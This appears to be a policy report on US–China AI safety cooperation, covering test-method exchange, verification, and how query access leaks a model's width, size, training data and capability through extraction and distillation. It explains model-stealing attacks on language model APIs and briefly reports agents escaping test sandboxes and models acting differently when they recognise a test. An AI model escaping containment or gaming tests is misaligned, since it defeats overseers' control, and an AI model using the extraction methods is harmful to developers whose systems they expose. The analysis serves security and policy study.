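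The same reasoning applied to other nuclear powers, but the United States did not treat them all alike. In the 2024 article *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether rivals share safety technology depends on how complicated it is. The leading state can share a simple device by describing the general idea and letting the other side's engineers work out the details. More complex devices depend on know-how that is hard to write down, so experts from both sides have to work together, often over a long period. That brings them closer to weapons secrets and requires a good deal of trust.

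Early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. American and Soviet experts had also been in contact earlier, which RAND considers important to the exchange's success. RAND says a lack of such contact impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances favoured sharing. American officials also worried that if Pakistan had better control over its weapons, it might keep them closer to readiness for launch, which could increase the overall risk.

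The motive for sharing PALs carries over to AI fairly well. The United States would be safer if Chinese models could not escape from their tests, and China would be safer if American ones could not. The other conditions are harder to meet. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, whereas work on AI safety can make AI more capable. RAND gives the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Researchers do it mainly to check that models are safe, but a few of their discoveries have led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips.

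Experts from the two countries also have little contact. The countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security near Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation there, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats. Experts outside government still met at the centre in July 2026.

The more basic difference is that the United States told the Soviet Union how a lock worked but did not let Soviet engineers take apart an American warhead. PALs are therefore a good precedent for exchanging safety methods, as Brookings recommends, but a much weaker one for letting a rival's experts test a secret model. RAND uses the PAL case to argue for engagement with China, but thinks it may be safer to avoid technical subjects and discuss matters such as incident reporting.

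### Where the case is weakest

The argument from public release fails for models that developers haven't released. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and a Chinese official who read about the attack would probably want to test that one first. China may be holding models back too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". If such models exist, American testers would learn a lot from them, which gives Beijing a reason to keep the testers out.

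A model without safeguards is also very different from the product on sale, as Hugging Face found while it was under attack. Its staff needed to analyse real attack commands and malicious code. The American models they tried first blocked the material, because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. They then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A foreign tester using a leading American model with the safeguards switched off would get help that a subscription does not provide, and from a stronger model than GLM-5.2.

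The case for access is weakest for abilities that matter in war. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, compared with an average of four months in general ability. A secret also doesn't have to last long to be useful to an attacker. If a tester learned of an unknown flaw in the software that runs American power stations, a few weeks might be enough to exploit it before anyone fixed it.

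Some evidence indicates that testers would gain less than this suggests. Axios reported that, even without a model like Mythos, researchers can already find many of the bugs it finds, and the security company Aisle claimed that its own system did better than Mythos on several tasks. Aisle sells that system, so its claim needs independent checking. Even if Aisle is right, a host would have to know which of a model's discoveries its rival could have made anyway, and would often have to decide on access before the tests showed what the model could find.

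## The case for separating the evidence from the secrets

Suppose China wants to know whether an American model can take over the controls of a power station without human help. It needs a yes or a no, or perhaps a success rate. The record of the test would contain far more, including the commands the model ran, the flaws it exploited and its reasoning. Chinese officials could decide how worried to be without seeing any of that.

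People who take a position between refusing testers and admitting them think a verifier needs a trustworthy answer to an agreed question, but not the model, its transcripts or its design. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they are trying to make cheating easier to catch without giving inspectors more to exploit.

The difficulty is making the answer trustworthy. People usually believe a test result because they watched the test or can repeat it, and they can do neither if the host withholds the transcripts. The rival also learns from a "yes" alone that such a model exists.

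There are three main ways to try to separate the evidence from the secrets. The two states can exchange testing methods, and perhaps results, while each tests its own models at home. The host can let the rival's experts test through a restricted interface that limits what they can ask, see, record and take away. Or a neutral person or body that both sides trust can test the model and report only the agreed findings. Governments have gone furthest with exchanging methods, probably because it is the only option that doesn't require giving outsiders access.

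### What the two sides would exchange

A testing method can be anything from a page of advice to working software. It may include the tasks, the program that scores the answers, the tools and prompts that testers give the model, and the rules for containing the model while it runs.

Brookings proposed in July 2026 that the United States and China begin with a short list of dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors serious enough to damage critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests for these before release and what it does to reduce them. Brookings wanted to keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and quoted the consultant Paul Triolo, who called the idea of such access "politically radioactive" in Washington.

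Matt Sheehan, the advocate of "AI safety in parallel", gave more specific examples at a Brookings event in October, which China Daily covered in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Experts could compare ways of testing whether a model might escape human control, and of testing models that behave differently once they recognise a test. They could also discuss how to stop models from escaping sandboxes, the closed environments where they run during tests, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

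### The dialogue of 2026

The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the talks drifted to trade and politics. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames the American side more, saying it relied on generalists from the State Department and the National Security Council. The channel did not continue under the next U.S. administration.

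The current dialogue began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. By July the planned agenda for Xi's return visit also included protecting intellectual property, as Asia Times (2026) reported, so American worries about leaks were part of the talks from early on.

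Trade negotiators then took charge. China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead the dialogue, and that their teams had held a first session during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The summit followed within days. In its fact sheet on the new dialogue and incident channel, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House gave the purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and promised a next round by November. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), was nearly identical but kept the term AI. Neither side mentioned exchanging test methods.

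The United States and China also disagreed about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A month later China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Comparing test methods could suit both, but Washington would probably resist turning a shared method into a world standard.

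Bessent went further than the September announcements when he spoke in New York on 10 November about exchanging best practices for testing. In the same speech he warned that "our interests will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention test methods or the dialogue. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but the foreign ministry gave no details or timeline, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*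 (2026).

Trump told reporters that having safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" was a good thing. When asked what that would mean, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day he said the two countries could work on safeguards together, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

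The only public basis for the exchange of methods is one sentence from the Treasury Secretary before the meeting. Officials may have exchanged something in Shenzhen without announcing it, but neither government is known to have given the other a test. The two presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why supporters ask for so little

Under the exchange Brookings proposes, each country would describe what it does and copy whatever it found useful from the other. Neither would adopt a test or hold back a model in return for the other doing so. The proposal follows the example of the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi both said that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, without either making his policy depend on the other's.

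This largely removes the need for verification. If a Chinese company learns a better way to contain its agents, it has its own reasons to use it, because escaped agents would damage its systems first. American officials would benefit even if they could never check whether the company had done so. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also thought arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because negotiators lack the data they would need. He suggested working on standards, principles and guidelines instead.

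The drawback is that the exchange can't support a bargain. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has argued that the talks should aim for agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. A government that delayed a model because its rival had promised to do the same would need to know whether the rival had kept the promise. Brookings avoids this problem by asking for no promises. But McGuire thinks, according to VOA, that the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear, so the kind of agreement he wants may be a long way off.

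RAND prefers non-technical subjects and lists several that officials could discuss. They could compare their risk-management frameworks, or "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take a particular precaution if a model reaches a particular level of ability. They could also discuss how to run a safety institute. The United States might learn more about incident reporting than it taught, since all three AI regulations that China had in January 2025 required some form of it.

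### What a test at home proves

Even if each side tests its own models with methods the other side knows, a rival still has to believe that the owner used those methods on the right model, tried hard and reported everything.

A developer's report that its own model passed a safety test may do little to reassure a rival state. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that a new American model is dangerous in some agreed way. A developer with a safe model would always report a pass, and one with a dangerous model would do so nine times out of ten, whether by testing lazily, choosing the most flattering result or lying. In 100 such cases, 70 reported passes would come from safe models and 27 from dangerous ones, so after a reported pass the officials should still think there was a 27 in 97 chance of danger, or about 28%. If their own experts ran the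 test, and would pass every safe model but miss only one dangerous model in five, a pass would lower the figure to 6 in 76, or about 8%.

An agreed method can narrow this gap by giving the developer fewer ways to make its model look safer without lying. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts, a developer that gives it one attempt will report a 10% success rate. One that gives it 20 independent attempts and counts any success will report about 88%, because the chance of failing every time is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Both reports are true, so a developer can choose either method without lying. If the two countries agreed on the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring, it couldn't make that choice without breaking the rules. If that cut the share of dangerous models reported as safe from nine in ten to five in ten, a pass would lower the officials' estimate of the chance that the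 model is dangerous to about 18%.

An agreed method does not stop the owner from testing a weaker version of the model or withholding a bad result. The owner could also train the model on the agreed questions so that it passes without being any safer. Using new questions each time would make that harder, but if the host writes them, the rival has to trust the host again.

Once a model is public, a rival can check the owner's honesty without special access by running the same test and comparing the results with what the owner reported. Suppose a Chinese developer reported a 15% success rate on an agreed biology test and then published the model's weights. American experts could download the model and run the test themselves. If they got 40%, they would have good reason to doubt the developer's next report, whereas several matching results would be a reason to believe it.

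At present, this approach would serve the United States better than China, because American companies seldom publish the weights of their best models, and a test of the public product would run into its safeguards. It also can't be used to test unreleased models.

### What the methods give away

Exchanging methods is itself a security risk because, as Bucknall and colleagues warned, a rival can use the elicitation techniques on its own models and train those models on the tests. Developers often train a model by letting it attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This requires tasks and a reliable way to tell success from failure, and a good automated test provides both.

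The US government evidently considers some of its tests too sensitive to publish, let alone share with China. The vetting under the June 2026 executive order will use a classified test of cyber abilities. (Asia Society describes the vetting as voluntary, though DW had called it a requirement.) The level at which officials start to worry about a model could reveal what they know about attacking and defending networks. Also in June, officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal testing agency, to stop publishing its evaluations of models while the government put the order into effect. China is therefore least likely to see the cyber tests it would most like to understand.

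A government can, however, share some of its safety work and keep the rest secret. Since April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to find out whether the models could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. The tests stay secret, but the agency and the company also built filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and they are sharing the method with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Those developers are not rival states, but a similar division might work with China. Asia Society suggests that the spread of weapons could be an easier subject to start with than cyberattacks, since neither government wants other countries or terrorists to get help from AI.

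Advice on containing models looks like the safest thing to exchange, because a stronger sandbox does little to make the model inside it more capable. RAND worries that if China could make its AI more reliable, it might use AI more widely, including in its armed forces, and so become a stronger opponent or have accidents in settings where they do more harm. That is possible, but Chinese developers have reasons to improve their containment without American help, and the same argument would count against almost any safety measure.

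### What is still gained

Even without proof, a better-contained Chinese agent is less likely to end up inside an American hospital's network. Regular meetings would also give each government people to call when something goes wrong. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel would probably need technical staff, an agreed threshold for notifying the other side, and laws in both countries requiring companies to report serious incidents. He thought whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

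It isn't clear who would do the work. Asia Society mainly argues that, in both countries, the people who know how to test models are not the people with authority. The Treasury leads for the United States but has a small staff and little experience with AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the expertise, but it can't block a release, and all its agreements with developers are voluntary. Since China has no central testing body, American testers might not have an obvious counterpart.

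If the two sides found the right people, those people could decide what counts as a dangerous result, how many attempts a model gets and which tools it may use. Any later test through a restricted interface or by a neutral intermediary would need the same decisions, because neither method can produce a verdict until the two governments agree on what to test and how.

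## How much queries reveal about a model's design and training data

If the two governments agreed on a test, Chinese experts could question an unreleased American model to find out how dangerous it was, but they could also use its answers to infer something about how the company built it. Recovering a model's parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) or its design is called model extraction. Most researchers who do this have the same access as a paying customer, so their results also show what a rival can learn without a test.

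Researchers have measured the width of several commercial models exactly, estimated the total size of others to within a factor of about three, and gotten some models to output passages of their training data. Nobody is known to have recovered all the weights of a large model by querying it.

### Why logits show a model's width

For each token, a language model summarises the text so far in a list of up to several thousand numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's width. The last layer combines these numbers into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, which is much larger than the width. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

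In a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 6, the last layer holds a fixed pair of weights for each token. It scores a token by multiplying each of the two hidden numbers by the matching weight and adding the results. If the hidden numbers are 3 and 1, the token "lamp", with weights 2 and −1, scores (2 × 3) + (−1 × 1) = 5.

| Token | Weights | Scores for prompt A (hidden numbers 3, 1) | Scores for prompt B (hidden numbers 1, 2) | Scores for prompt C (hidden numbers 5, 0) |
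|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| stone | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| cloud | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| lamp | 2, −1 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| grass | −1, 1 | −2 | 1 | −5 |
| bread | 1, 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

A tester who sees the scores but not the weights or the hidden numbers can still check whether list C is a mixture of lists A and B. The scores for "river" and "stone" require 3x + y = 5 and x + 2y = 0, so x is 2 and y is −1. Doubling list A and subtracting list B also gives list C's other four scores (5, 10, −5 and 5), so C is a mixture. The same will happen with every later prompt, because two hidden numbers can vary in only two independent ways. If the model had a width of 3, the third list would almost always contain scores that no mixture of the first two could produce. The tester therefore collects lists until each new one is a mixture of the earlier ones, and the number of independent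 lists is the width.

The tester can recover the last layer's weights only up to changes that the hidden numbers could offset. For example, if every weight were twice as large and every hidden number half as large, the scores would be the same.

In a real model, rounding errors keep any list from being an exact mixture of the others. Researchers therefore use a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, to measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and look for the point where the variation suddenly drops almost to nothing. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop comes at 2,047.

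### The 2024 attacks

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this argument in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to measure the widths of five models that OpenAI was selling in January 2024. They first tested it on six open models, and for five of them the result was within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757, although its nominal width is 768. They found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions, so the measurement was correct.

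No company the researchers knew of gave customers the full list of logits. But OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers raise or lower a token's logit with a setting called logit bias, for instance to block an unwanted word. The researchers could combine the two features to reconstruct the full list a few logits at a time.

Using queries, researchers found that OpenAI's ada model had a width of 1,024, babbage 2,048 and babbage-002 1,536, for $1 or $2 each. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT, cost $200 and $800. OpenAI had given permission for the work and confirmed all five results, but asked the team not to publish the GPT-3.5 widths. The researchers also recovered the whole last layer of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12. They estimated that doing the same to the GPT-3.5 models would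 cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not try it, to protect the weights.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*) independently collected nearly 6,000 score lists from a version of GPT-3.5 for under $1,000. The variation in the lists dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th dimensions, which suggested a width in that range. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted answers can only make a model look wider. Most known models of that width have about seven billion parameters, so they thought GPT-3.5 probably had a similar number active at a time. Its total could be much larger if it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

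Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from the leak by itself, and Finlayson and colleagues said that a competitor could not improve its own models by knowing the width. The last layer is also a small part of a large model. In Meta's open model LLaMA 65B, it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million of the model's 65 billion parameters (0.4%).

The same mathematics can help a tester check whether the host has swapped models. Finlayson and colleagues found that the set of score lists a model can produce forms a signature. A list from one training snapshot of a Pythia model didn't fit the snapshots just before or after it. A visiting team with full logits could check that the model it tested on Friday had the same last layer as the one it tested on Monday. If the host had altered only the earlier layers or the hidden instructions, the signature would stay the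 same, but the scores for a repeated prompt would change. If the host hides its logits to protect the design, the team can't run this check.

### What still works on commercial products

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the 2024 work. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most commercial providers now return a score only for the token the model outputs and no longer let customers bias the others.

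Some providers still return log probabilities. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent a request to every model service listed on OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many companies' models. Of the 710 services that answered, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, and most of those gave them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. The 2024 methods also needed a way to get unlikely tokens into that list.

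Finlayson and colleagues had written that nobody knew how to recover full score lists without logit bias. Ellis and colleagues measured the width without full lists. They wrote prompts strange enough that the model's next token was close to random, and sent each prompt many times. Eventually the model produced many of the same tokens in reply to different prompts, so the researchers could line up those tokens' scores in a table like the one above.

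The results were much less precise than in 2024. On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average, though it was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. The method typically used about 400 billion tokens per model, at 12 to 190 times the cost of the earlier attack. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would be $400,000. To finish within a month, a visiting team would have to process about 150,000 tokens every second, which the host would almost certainly notice. The researchers have not reported trying the method on a closed product, and the largest model they tested had 30 billion parameters.

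Even a few logits can reveal details of a model's input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) used only the top 20 logits to predict details of an input that nobody had asked the model about, and often did better than chance. Developers' hidden instructions are also part of the input, and Finlayson and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed hidden prompts from model outputs. A tester with logits might therefore learn how the developer had told the model to behave.

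### Estimating size from speed and price

Knowing how many parameters a model has helps a rival estimate the computing power needed to run a similar one. A bigger model does more arithmetic per token, so on the same chips it is usually slower and more expensive to run. If a company sells one model at $2 per million tokens and another at $6, and the second is also three times slower, a customer might guess that it uses about three times as many parameters per token. But the company might be running the second model on older chips, serving fewer customers on each chip, or making more profit on it. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), Epoch AI has estimated sizes this way and acknowledges that the results could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

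Timing can also give a rough idea of how many layers a model has. Ellis and colleagues sent long prompts and asked for very short answers, so that the model spent most of its time reading. For long enough prompts, they approximated the delay as

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt, d the width, and α and β are constants. They fitted the constants on open models of known design. Once they had an estimate of the width, L was the only unknown, and they could then estimate the total number of parameters. For models with at least three billion parameters, the estimates of layers and total size were off by roughly 50% on average, even when the researchers used the correct width. The errors for smaller models were often over 100%.

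This part of the method needed only ten million tokens, but it required knowing how fast the host's equipment was. A foreign tester would have no price list for an unreleased model and might not know which chips it ran on.

### Estimating size from memorised facts

Other researchers measure how much a model has memorised instead of examining the equipment. Better design can improve a model's reasoning without making it bigger, but a model can't work out the founding year of an obscure museum by reasoning. It has to store the year, which takes parameters.

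Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and gave them to 93 open models of known size. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points. Li used this relationship to estimate the size of closed models from their scores. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size.

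This method gives an estimate of about 3.5 trillion parameters for Claude Fable 5, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. The estimate also applies to Mythos 5, since the two share an underlying model. An outsider with access only to the public product could therefore estimate the size of the restricted one, and testing Mythos 5 itself might add little information about its size.

Refusals can distort the estimates badly. Li estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has about 890 billion parameters, but that Opus 4.8, a later model in the same line, has only about 240 billion. Li thinks the estimate fell because the later model refused to answer more often, not because it was smaller.

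Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, used famous texts instead of obscure facts. The test gave a model a few words from works such as *Hamlet*, the Bible or the US Constitution and checked whether it could supply the next word. Larger models do this better. Nikolić calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 had at least 433 billion parameters and GPT-5.4 at least 111 billion. Li's ranges for the two models, 503 billion to 5.1 trillion and 334 billion to 3.4 trillion, are consistent with these minimums. The minimums can be far below the true size. For an open model with a trillion parameters, the method gave a minimum of 111 billion. The method also requires a model that answers without reasoning first, because reasoning could improve the guesses.

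Comparing wrong answers can show how models are related. Two unrelated models asked for a date in an obscure museum's history will usually invent different years, so models that often invent the same one probably have a common ancestor. From such comparisons, Li inferred that OpenAI had trained each successive model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 from scratch, rather than continuing to train the previous one. Testers could use this method to find out whether an unreleased model was trained from scratch or refined from one already on sale, which might reveal how much the developer had spent on it.

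### What a model reveals about its training data

Language models memorise some of their training text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10% of training passages. If a developer trained a model on ten trillion tokens, a hypothetical but plausible figure, even 0.1% would be ten billion tokens. Earlier research summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data.

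Researchers usually test whether a model has memorized training text by taking a known passage of 100 tokens, giving the model the first 50 and checking whether it continues with exactly the next 50. This works only for texts the tester already has. To find others, the tester has to get the model to recite text without a cue. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues did this in 2023 with earlier versions of ChatGPT, using simple, repetitive strings of text that got past its safeguards.

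A government might use the first method to check whether a rival's developer had trained on its stolen documents. The result could easily mislead, because a model can produce a sentence it never saw in training. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), researchers used one published procedure to get Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, to reproduce a famous line by the ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same procedure also produced a statement of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after Meta trained the model. The researchers concluded that testers need to compare suspected training texts with similar texts the model can't have seen. If the model reproduces the suspected texts much better, it has probably memorised them. If it doesn't, the developer may still have used the documents, since models don't memorise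 most of their training data.

A model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, can reveal some information about the training data. Developers often build its vocabulary by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joining the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. The order of the joins shows how common each pair was. As an invented example, suppose that in every thousand pairs, English text has 30 of "th" and 6 of "ch", while German text has 2 of "th" and 26 of "ch". If a tokenizer joined "ch" before "th", and its sample contained only these two languages, the sample must have been more than half German. Thousands of such comparisons can narrow down the mixture of languages and computer code in the sample.

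*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used this method to estimate that 39% of the data used to build the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o was in languages other than English, and that about 60% of the data for the GPT-3.5 and Claude tokenizers was code. The data used to build a tokenizer may differ from the data later used to train the model. The method needs the tokenizer's ordered list of joined pairs, so a developer that publishes its tokenizer has already made these estimates possible, and testing the model adds nothing to them.

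### Why nobody has recovered a large model's weights

Researchers can recover all the weights of some very small networks from the networks' answers to queries. The methods mostly work on networks that use a rule called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A graph of such a network's output is made of straight pieces, and each bend shows where one unit inside the network switches on or off. A tester can find the bends by making small changes to the input, then use them to locate the units and calculate their weights.

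Carlini and colleagues gave several reasons why this fails on commercial language models. The input is made of tokens, so a tester can't move a fraction of the way from "cat" to "dog". Most such models use smooth activation functions, which leave no bends. They also contain components that the methods can't handle, return answers with limited precision, and are many orders of magnitude larger than any network anyone has extracted. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend their own attack past the last layer.

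Smooth activation functions may be less of an obstacle to recovering a model's weights than previously thought. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) measured how the output of a block inside a small image-recognition model curved as they changed its input. From 8,193 queries, they recovered the directions of the block's first set of weights closely, though not perfectly. They then built a replacement block, and the model using it agreed with the original on more than 92% of images.

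But the researchers already knew the block's design, and they could send any numbers they liked directly into it and read what came out. An ordinary chat product allows none of this. The number of queries needed to recover even part of one block also rises with the square of the width. Their formula gives 8,193 queries for a width of 64 and about 34 million for a width of 4,096.

Recovering a model's weights from its answers also requires a minimum amount of output. A trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each amount to 8 trillion bits, and a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most about 17 bits. Unless the weights could be compressed, even a perfect method would need at least 480 billion tokens of text. If the model had a width of 4,096 and returned full lists of logits at 16-bit precision, each list could convey up to about 65,000 bits, and about 120 million lists might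 be enough. Nobody has a method that comes close to either minimum, and a rival would get more useful results by training its own model on the answers.

### Which test conditions help the tester

Full logits make a model's width easy to measure. The tester needs only slightly more lists of logits than the width, so a few thousand answers would be enough, compared with hundreds of billions of tokens when the host shows one score at a time. Ordinary questions work as well as strange ones if they are varied. If a host approved 5,000 harmless biology questions for a model with a width of 4,096 and returned full logits, the answers would probably reveal the width.

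A limit on the number of queries does less to hide the model's total size. Li's method uses 1,400 short questions and Nikolić's about 123,000, and both need only text. A host that let testers ask the model obscure factual questions, or have it complete lines from *Hamlet*, would therefore let them roughly estimate its size. Switching off extended reasoning helps testers use Nikolić's method, and removing the model's tendency to refuse would probably make Li's more accurate. Accurate timing helps testers most when they know which chips the host uses.

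Memorised text is easier to extract when testers can write their own prompts, sample many answers and work without safeguards that stop the model from reciting. Testers who want to prove that the developer used a particular document in training also benefit from having similar documents written after that training ended.

Testers can learn the most about a model's weights when they can feed numbers into its inner layers and read the results. Researchers may ask for this access to study how the model works, and a host could grant it without realising that it also makes the weights easier to extract.

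Being on site gives inspectors other ways to learn about a model. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker running software on the same server as a model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers. An inspector who could measure a chip's power consumption might try to calculate the model's weights from it, but *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) found that the number of measurements needed seemed to grow exponentially with the number of layers. Attacking an image model with 21 layers already took a lot of resources, and the researchers thought their methods were unlikely to work on large language models, which can have about a hundred layers.

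## How much capability can be copied from a model's answers

A rival that can't recover a model's weights can still use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, but American officials and developers say Chinese laboratories have distilled competitors' models without permission on an industrial scale. A visiting test team would get far fewer answers than those campaigns collected, but it might get better ones than any customer can.

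### Training on another model's answers

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing software. It collects 50,000 broken programs and asks the teacher to fix each one. It runs the repaired programs and keeps the fixes that work as training examples. The student then reads each broken program and tries to predict the teacher's fix, one token at a time.

For each token, the training software computes a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. The penalty is about 2.3 if p was 0.1 and about 0.7 if p was 0.5. The software adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the total penalty and repeats this over all the examples. A student that has learned from thousands of fixes should start to write similar ones for programs it has never seen.

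A copier who can see logits learns more from each answer. If the teacher assigned a 60% probability to the token it chose, 30% to another and 10% to a third, the copier can train the student to match all three probabilities.

The teacher can also help by setting or marking tasks for reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts instead of training it to imitate answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude models grade answers against a marking scheme. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu, the Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests.

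### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

A model asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both should answer 401. A student that trains on the answer alone learns one number. The teacher's raw reasoning might count 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, find that 66 numbers are in both groups, and subtract 66 twice. It might then check the method on the numbers from 1 to 15, where the six that qualify are easy to list. A student that learns to predict those steps practices a method that works on other questions, and practices checking its own work.

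Reasoning also gives the copier more to train on. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before an answer of a few dozen tokens, and the student model learns a little from each token.

Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning "the most valuable kind of data" for distillers, as quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Customers therefore see only a summary of that reasoning. Distillers have responded by trying to get Claude to repeat or restate the hidden reasoning, and have sometimes succeeded.

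A foreign safety team that asked for raw reasoning would therefore be asking for the material that copiers want most and developers guard hardest.

### The campaigns alleged in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of one request and the model's response. It said they had concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and the reasoning that lets a model work as an agent. Anthropic identified them mainly from network addresses and account data, and some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

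Its September report described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories.

| Company | Exchanges in Anthropic's February account | Exchanges in Anthropic's September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
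| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| SenseTime | not named | no figure |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories mostly went through resellers that hide who the customer is. Some also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies for training. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user probably linked to the Chinese military submitted surveillance footage, thinking he was using Moonshot's model.

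The counts are a poor guide to how much training data each company got, because they cover different periods and not every exchange gives a student model an example to learn from. Anthropic attributed over three million exchanges during ten days in June to Zhipu, but said Zhipu had used most of them to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

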